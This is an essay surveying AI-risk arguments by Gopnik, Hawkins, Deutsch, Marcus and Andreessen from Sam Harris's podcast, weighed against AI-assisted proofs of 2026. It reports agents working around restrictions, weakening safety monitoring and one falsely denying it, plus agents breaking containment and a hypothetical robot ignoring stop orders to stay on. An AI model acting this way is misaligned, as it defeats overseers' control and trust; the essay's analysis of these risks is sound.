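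Her claim about trade-offs is a more basic objection, because it questions whether superintelligence is possible. But a collection of machines may not face the same trade-offs as a single brain. A person can't think like a four-year-old and a thirty-five-year-old at the same time, whereas a company could run a thousand programs that explore and pass their discoveries to others that put them to use. A machine also doesn't have to surpass people at everything to be dangerous. It could be far worse than a four-year-old at learning about toys and still be better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

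Gopnik's other argument, in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, does bear on danger. She argues that today's AI is not an intelligence but a cultural technology, like writing, printing and libraries, that lets people use what other people know. A library has no goals, so it has no reason to deceive anyone or resist being closed. People can do great harm with such a technology, as they have with printing, but the danger comes from its users. This argument would reassure someone who fears Yudkowsky's kind of disaster, provided that AI systems continue to have no goals.

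### Hawkins: a map has no motives

Hawkins spoke to Harris in July 2021, soon after publishing *A Thousand Brains*, though the documentary's published description does not list him. He argues that intelligence consists of a model of the world learned by the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the brain. The model includes the feel of a coffee cup, the sound of a voice and the meaning of words. Hunger, fear and sexual desire come from older parts of the brain, which he says engineers can leave out when they copy the neocortex. In the book, he compares the result to a map, which can show the way to a place but has no wish to go there. Andreessen made a similar claim in 2023, that machines have no wants.

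Many neuroscientists would object that the division is too neat, since the neocortex evolved from structures that reptiles also have and depends on older regions to work, but the argument can still hold despite this objection. *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly distinguishes a cortex that learns largely from scratch from the older systems that ground human motives. But it concludes that the danger depends on how engineers design the part that supplies the motives.

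Hawkins agrees that useful machines need goals. Construction robots sent to Mars, for example, would be useless if they just lay in the sun. But robots with the goal of building a colony also have the instrumental goal of staying switched on, even if leaving out the old brain means they don't fear death or value survival for its own sake.

He replies in the book that a machine would have to accept its first instruction and then ignore the order to stop, and he asks why anyone would design it that way. He expects engineers to build in safeguards, like those in a car that brakes for an obstacle even while the driver is pressing the accelerator. But designers could create this flaw without intending to. If they reward robots for progress on the colony, obeying an order to stop reduces that reward, unless the designers reward obedience more. The braking system is reliable because "don't hit things"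 is easy to specify and carmakers have had many crashes to learn from.

Events since 2021 also count against the idea that AI needs something like an old brain to cause trouble. Nobody gave recent AI agents hunger or fear, but Aaronson (2026) says in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that some have broken out of containment and conspired to hack websites. He recalls that computer scientists used to name these events as warning signs that would come before any real danger.

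According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account, Harris argued to Hawkins that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers couldn't follow what was going on inside them. He also argued that there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger. Hawkins granted the risk but denied that it was existential. People could put bad things in computers, he said, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that". The listener was unconvinced because such norms can fall away.

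The best part of Hawkins's case is the distinction between bad outcomes and existential risk, a topic listed for Making Sense's *The Future of Intelligence* (2021). After a bad outcome, however terrible, the survivors can repair the damage and change the rules. To prevent such a recovery, his book argues, a machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport, or some means of blackmail such as nuclear weapons. That is why more than one person must agree to launch a missile. Someone can accept everything Yudkowsky says about goals and still doubt that a machine could gain that much power. But the obstacles to gaining it depend on how people arrange the world, and they weaken as people hand more control to machines.

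### What AI-written mathematics shows

All three have doubted that current AI is on the way to real intelligence. In the Sana interview, Deutsch said that LLMs had perhaps doubled his writing speed and were going in a great direction, but one "almost the opposite" of that towards AGI. He had returned to Harris's podcast that May for *Strange Truths* (2025), which covered superintelligence and the alignment problem, among other subjects. In Life With Machines' *AI Isn’t Intelligent*, Hawkins dismisses deep learning as elaborate pattern matching, though he expects AI modelled on the brain to surpass people eventually.

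Then, in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and separate proofs about algebraic complexity, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The complexity result was VP ≠ VNP, open since the late 1970s, which Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a quick way to find the determinant of a large grid. The AI-written proofs, from Anthropic and then OpenAI, show that there is no quick way to find the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power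 of the grid's size.

Deutsch can't dismiss this as mere mathematics, because he says in Naval's *Deutsch Files III* that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as knowledge of physics or psychology. So if the proofs are new knowledge, his own theory suggests that something creative produced them. He could answer that proving a given statement is like adding 357 to 753, his example to Sana of mindless thinking with a well-defined objective. A gardener, by contrast, figures out what the garden should be while working on it. But nobody calls Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem mindless, even though he had a well-defined objective that someone else had set.

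Deutsch's better answer is that the machines don't choose their problems. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, similarly notes that for OpenAI's earlier results, people supplied both the problems and the history of work on them. VentureBeat reports that humans still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. This limit is real, but it can become an excuse for dismissing AI. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who denied that AI is creative because no AI has come up with a question on a par with Riemann's, though hardly any mathematician has either.

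Deutsch has at least accepted a definite test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The November results include a candidate framework for quantizing gravity, but that isn't a solution, and the test also requires the machine to have chosen the problem. His agreement is hard to reconcile with what he told Sana, that the sign of AGI would be a theory of what general intelligence is, not something found in a machine.

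Deutsch, who values explanations above all, could also object that the machines have proved theorems but left the explaining to people. A computer can certify every line of a proof without anyone learning why the theorem is true. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Whether the objection is fair depends on what mathematicians find when they study the proofs.

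The results weaken Gopnik's comparison with libraries more, since nobody had written a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a library to hold. She can still say that the systems depend on centuries of human mathematics, but so do mathematicians. The results don't undermine her claim about several abilities, because a computer can check a proof exactly, and success there reveals little about learning from a messy world as a child does. Hawkins's position is the weakest, because if pattern matching can settle problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, calling a system a pattern matcher no longer tells us much about what it can't do.

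Deutsch's doubts about LLMs also undermine his reassurance about AI. In 2015 Harris described a machine with godlike abilities and no consciousness. Deutsch thought such a machine implausible, but said that anything creative would still need a morality and would begin with ours. This reassurance applies only to machines that are creative in his sense. If the systems that proved these theorems are not creative in that sense, he has given no reason to expect them to have a morality, and his objection to shackling them no longer applies.

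## The 2023 debates with Marcus and Andreessen, and Harris's position since

Marcus shares Hawkins's low opinion of deep learning, but this makes him more worried about AI. He is a cognitive scientist who studied how children learn language, and he founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Harris interviewed him together with Russell in March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. That June Harris debated Andreessen, an investor with great hopes for AI and little fear of it.

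### Marcus: unreliable machines are dangerous too

Marcus's technical complaint is much older than ChatGPT. He told Hoffmann, who interviewed him for a computing magazine, that neural networks as people usually use them are function approximators, meaning that they fit a formula to their training examples and use it to fill the gaps between those examples. They do well on cases that resemble the examples and may fail badly on others. In his book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it answered 1110. A person would have guessed that the rule was to copy the number, but the network had never been trained on an example with a 1 in the last place.

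In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus complained more broadly that deep learning picks up correlations without understanding how the world works. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he recalls telling the New York Times in December 2022 that ChatGPT made for "nifty" demonstrations but was unreliable and understood neither the physical world nor the psychological one.

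A machine-generated summary of the Making Sense episode with Russell gives two newer examples. An LLM trained on many multiplication problems still failed at four-digit ones, whereas a child who has learned long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length. Human players had also found a way to beat superhuman Go programs, which could fail to detect that an opponent was encircling a large group of their stones. Russell, the worried guest, cited the Go games himself, so he and the supposed sceptic agreed about much of this.

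Marcus and Russell disagreed about whether better engineering would make AI safe. Marcus hoped for systems whose reasoning people could inspect, and Russell replied that even a highly competent and reliable system would pose the control problem. Russell is right that reliability doesn't help if the goal is wrong, since a machine that reliably pursues a bad goal is worse than one that keeps failing. But if people could follow the machine's reasoning, they would have a better chance of noticing the bad goal in time.

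Marcus's most urgent fear in 2023 was misinformation. LLMs could produce convincing false text for almost no money, so a propagandist could now generate any number of versions of a story, with invented references to medical journals. He told Lux Capital, an investment firm with its own podcast, that the difficulty of telling real content from fake was "100% of what keeps me up at night right now." This fear is consistent with his low opinion of LLMs, because a system that tends to make things up is unfit to give medical advice but can still be useful to a propagandist.

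The guests also blamed the internet's business model. Advertisers pay for attention, so recommendation algorithms promote whatever keeps people watching, whether or not it is true. This is already a small example of Russell's problem, because companies gave a system the simple goal of engagement and it affected politics in ways nobody had asked for. Russell proposed marking videos with their time and origin so that viewers could check them, and creating a regulator for algorithms, modeled on the US agency that approves medicines.

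Later that month an open letter called on AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Skeptic lists Marcus among the signers, along with Russell, Tegmark and more than 33,000 others. The labs didn't pause. Marcus's signature was consistent with his view that LLMs were overrated, because he also thought that companies were giving unreliable systems to millions of people.

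Marcus also worries about the longer term. On The Good Fight, the political scientist Yascha Mounk's podcast, he said the industry was on the wrong path to superintelligence, but that superior AI might seriously threaten humanity when it came. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a discussion with Marcus and Yudkowsky, and guesses that the host wanted three people with widely different worldviews who all accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong. It is therefore misleading to call Marcus a sceptic about AI risk, though he is one about LLMs. He could accept all three assumptions of Harris's 2016 argument and still think that today's methods will not produce superintelligence.

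### Marcus and the Riemann proof

The results of late 2026 count somewhat against Marcus's technical doubts. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he had forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He added that many people would agree that scaling, or training larger models on more data, had reached diminishing returns. By his own count, sixteen of his seventeen confident predictions for 2025 had come true.

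On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's LLM, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing". But he pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and argued that AGI would not have needed him. He also complained that the proof takes up 250,000 pages and has so far taught nobody any general lessons about mathematics.

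Marcus is right about how the proof came about, but his argument about AGI is weak. Mathematicians also work in pairs for months, and this doesn't show that either of them lacks general intelligence. Not every recent result depends on one expert's guidance, and the claim of diminishing returns now looks wrong. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI used a method from his unpublished work, which the company denies.

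His complaint about reliability holds up better. Lean rejects every faulty step, so an LLM can make thousands of mistakes on the way to a correct proof, but there is no such checker for medical advice or a news story. Marcus has also long recommended "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with older, rule-based methods. In April 2026 he argued in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that such hybrids were a better starting point than LLMs alone and might generalise better. An LLM that works with a proof-checker is arguably a hybrid of this kind, so he can take some credit. But the proof is evidence against his picture of a system that only fills gaps between examples, and against Hawkins's talk of pattern matching.

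Yudkowsky drew a much darker conclusion from the same proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as calling it the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" that people had named in advance. He thought the methods would make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is too weak for a bomb but comes from a process that might go further. But only some work on AI can be tested this way. Engineers can measure whether a new model is faster or predicts text better, but they have no equivalent of Lean for checking whether it has the goals they intended. If Yudkowsky is right about the methods, capability will improve faster than alignment.

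Marcus remains critical of the industry. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists fake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking that October, and says it isn't hard to argue that the technology has been a net loss to society. A list of harms doesn't establish this without a comparable account of the benefits, and he concedes that friends have got a lot out of it for coding and that the effects on jobs have been smaller than some people expected. In November he repeated his doubts about the industry's reliability and profits in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026). He also wants stronger regulation, and argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that companies cannot be left to police themselves. A week later, Moriarty (2026) reported his warning that AI will cost human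 lives in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

### Andreessen: a toaster will not come alive

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and then Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He also sits on Meta's board. In his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published by a16z in June 2023, he suggests that people who earn their living by warning about AI are suspect for that reason. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen, who earns his living by investing in AI. But he also writes that questioning people's motives isn't enough, and the arguments are worth judging on their merits.

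*Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023) lists the importance of intelligence as the first topic of Harris's conversation with Andreessen. In his essay, Andreessen argues that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, from health to resolving conflicts, and that human intelligence has raised living standards some 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He argues that AI would add to that intelligence, so slowing it down would lead to more deaths and less wealth. Harris had already agreed that intelligence is important in his TED talk, where he called it our most valuable resource and said that we want machines to help cure diseases.

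Andreessen's evidence shows that intelligence is good for whoever has it. Human intelligence has been very good for humans and much less good for the other great apes. If AI is a tool that makes people smarter, his conclusion follows. But if it is a separate agent, people may be in the position of the apes, and past human progress is no reason to expect that they will benefit. Andreessen's argument assumes that people will stay in control, which Harris doubts.

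Andreessen responds that the idea of a murderous AI is a "category error". He argues that living things have motives because they evolved in a struggle to survive, but that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Hawkins had made a similar point about machines without an old brain.

The difficulty with Andreessen's argument is the word "want". He gives a good reason to think that machines have no inborn hunger or hatred, but Harris's worry was never about malice. A goal, in the sense that matters to Harris, is only a result that a system's actions tend to bring about. A chess program feels no desire to keep its king, but it will move the king out of danger every time. Training can produce a system with goals in this sense, as evolution can.

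Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific and asks what evidence would show that it was wrong. That is a fair question about extinction, because nobody can test that prediction by waiting to see if it comes true. But people can test less drastic predictions, including his own claim that AI doesn't have goals.

### The agents that got round their restrictions

In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published evidence on this. Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI described agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so.

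None of these systems is alive or had ancestors that fought for survival, and nobody asked them to do these things. Andreessen could reply that they were only carrying out tasks people had given them. They probably were, but an ordinary task is enough to cause trouble, as with Russell's coffee-fetching machine. Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals therefore looks false in the sense that matters for safety, even if AI has no feelings.

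The cases are still far from the disaster Yudkowsky describes. They don't show a machine that pursues power for its own sake, or that has any aim once its task is over. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. OpenAI said its agents' behaviour might be benign over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. It is also hard to tell from the reports how common such behaviour is without knowing how many tasks went well.

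Marcus's work suggests instead that LLMs break rules because they don't really understand them. If so, one might expect their errors to go in all directions, but these agents mostly erred on the side of getting the job done. That may be partly a selection effect, since an agent that misunderstood a rule and gave up would probably not have appeared in an incident report. Which explanation is right may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a bank account or a power station.

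### Regulation, jobs and China

Andreessen's case against regulation draws on a theory about Prohibition in the United States. Baptists wanted the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it so they could profit from selling illegal alcohol. He casts sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists, and companies that want the government to shut out their competitors as the bootleggers. His modern example is the banking reform of 2010, which was supposed to deal with "too big to fail" banks but left them bigger.

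This is a good reason to read any proposed rule carefully, but it can't show that a rule is wrong. Bootleggers would have profited from Prohibition whether or not alcohol was ruining lives. The objection does have some force against Harris's own 2016 suggestion of something like a Manhattan Project, which would put a few large institutions in charge of the technology.

Andreessen also says that stopping AI would take a world government that watched every computer, because AI is made only of mathematics and code. Bostrom's turnkey totalitarianism and Yudkowsky's plan for off switches in the world's graphics chips suggest that this is not a caricature. But the most advanced models also take a great deal of money to develop. Marcus cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion. A government could inspect the few companies able to spend that much and leave personal computers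 alone, though this would do nothing about the smaller models that people have already copied.

Misuse is the only risk raised by AI's critics that Andreessen accepts. He replies that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and that defenders can use AI too. But punishing someone for releasing a plague does little to contain it, and defenders may need time that attackers don't. During the hacking of October 2026, Marcus quoted Anthropic's Jason Clinton as telling security chiefs that things would get a lot worse before they got better, and that they had to hold on for about eighteen months. If Clinton is right, Andreessen may be correct about defence in the long run but have underestimated the damage before then.

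On jobs, he argues that machines make goods cheaper and that people spend the savings on other things, which creates new work. Past technologies did raise employment and wages, and AI's modest effects so far fit his view. He extends the argument to machines that replace all human labour and predicts that spending power would soar, but this doesn't follow. If a machine can do any job for a dollar an hour, including the newly created ones, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that, and a dollar an hour may not cover the rent even if many goods are nearly free. People would need some claim on the wealth other than wages. Harris had made this point in his TED talk, where he imagined a few trillionaires on the covers of business magazines while everyone else was free to starve.

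Andreessen thinks the greatest risk is that China wins the AI race, and he wants the West to build as fast as it can. Harris shares part of this fear. In a video for Big Think, he asks what a hostile totalitarian society would do "if it had God-like power", and says we don't want to find out. But he thinks the real solution is enough political sanity and global cooperation to end the arms race, so that neither side has reason to fear the other. Winning only helps if the winner can control what it has built, and rushing makes control less likely. Harris doesn't explain in that passage, though, how to get cooperation from a government he regards as dangerous, and Andreessen could fairly ask what the West should do in the meantime.

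### Harris since 2023

Harris has kept inviting guests who fear AI, though he doesn't necessarily share all their views. In August 2023 he spoke to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was building AI as well as warning about it. Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* is about whether societies can contain powerful technologies. In 2026 the guests included Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl has long argued, much as Marcus does, that correlations alone don't amount to understanding.

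The most alarming claims came from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares in September 2025. In that episode, Yudkowsky says that making an AI is a little like growing an organism, because its builders don't write and understand each line of code. Soares says that nobody is close to being able to give such a system a goal that it would keep after becoming superintelligent, so he thinks it is pointless to argue yet about which goal to choose. Yudkowsky also distinguishes between easy and hard predictions, and says it has never been easy to predict exactly how AI will develop. A spectator can similarly predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. But the spectator's prediction is based on games grandmasters have already played, and there is no such record for a superintelligence.

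Harris is less definite than this when speaking for himself. In his TED talk, he argued that people were failing to respond to a danger they could see coming, but he gave no figure for how likely disaster is. By Summify's account, he admitted that he leans heavily towards one side, but he didn't give odds there either. He has been no more specific about regulation, since a Manhattan Project and a politically saner world are large ambitions rather than proposals for a law.

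Sam Harris's recent interest in companies and their incentives is clearest in his 2026 conversation with Tristan Harris, a critic of social media who is not related to him. *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* covers the race between AI labs, possible cooperation between the United States and China, and what the podcast's description calls "the psychology of tech CEOs indifferent to extinction risk", a phrase that assumes such executives exist. Another topic is the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries that can neglect their citizens because they live off oil instead of taxes. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies might have less reason to care what people want. This is a problem for Andreessen's argument even if he is right that everything will become cheap, because people who are no longer needed may find it hard to insist on their share.

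In The Singju Post's transcript, Tristan Harris argues that people look at what a technology makes possible and forget to ask what its makers' incentives make probable. He says everything he and his colleagues predicted about social media came true, and mentions shorter attention spans and more extreme content. Sam Harris adds "hyper-partisanship" to the list, but doesn't ask which predictions failed or how much of the change social media caused.
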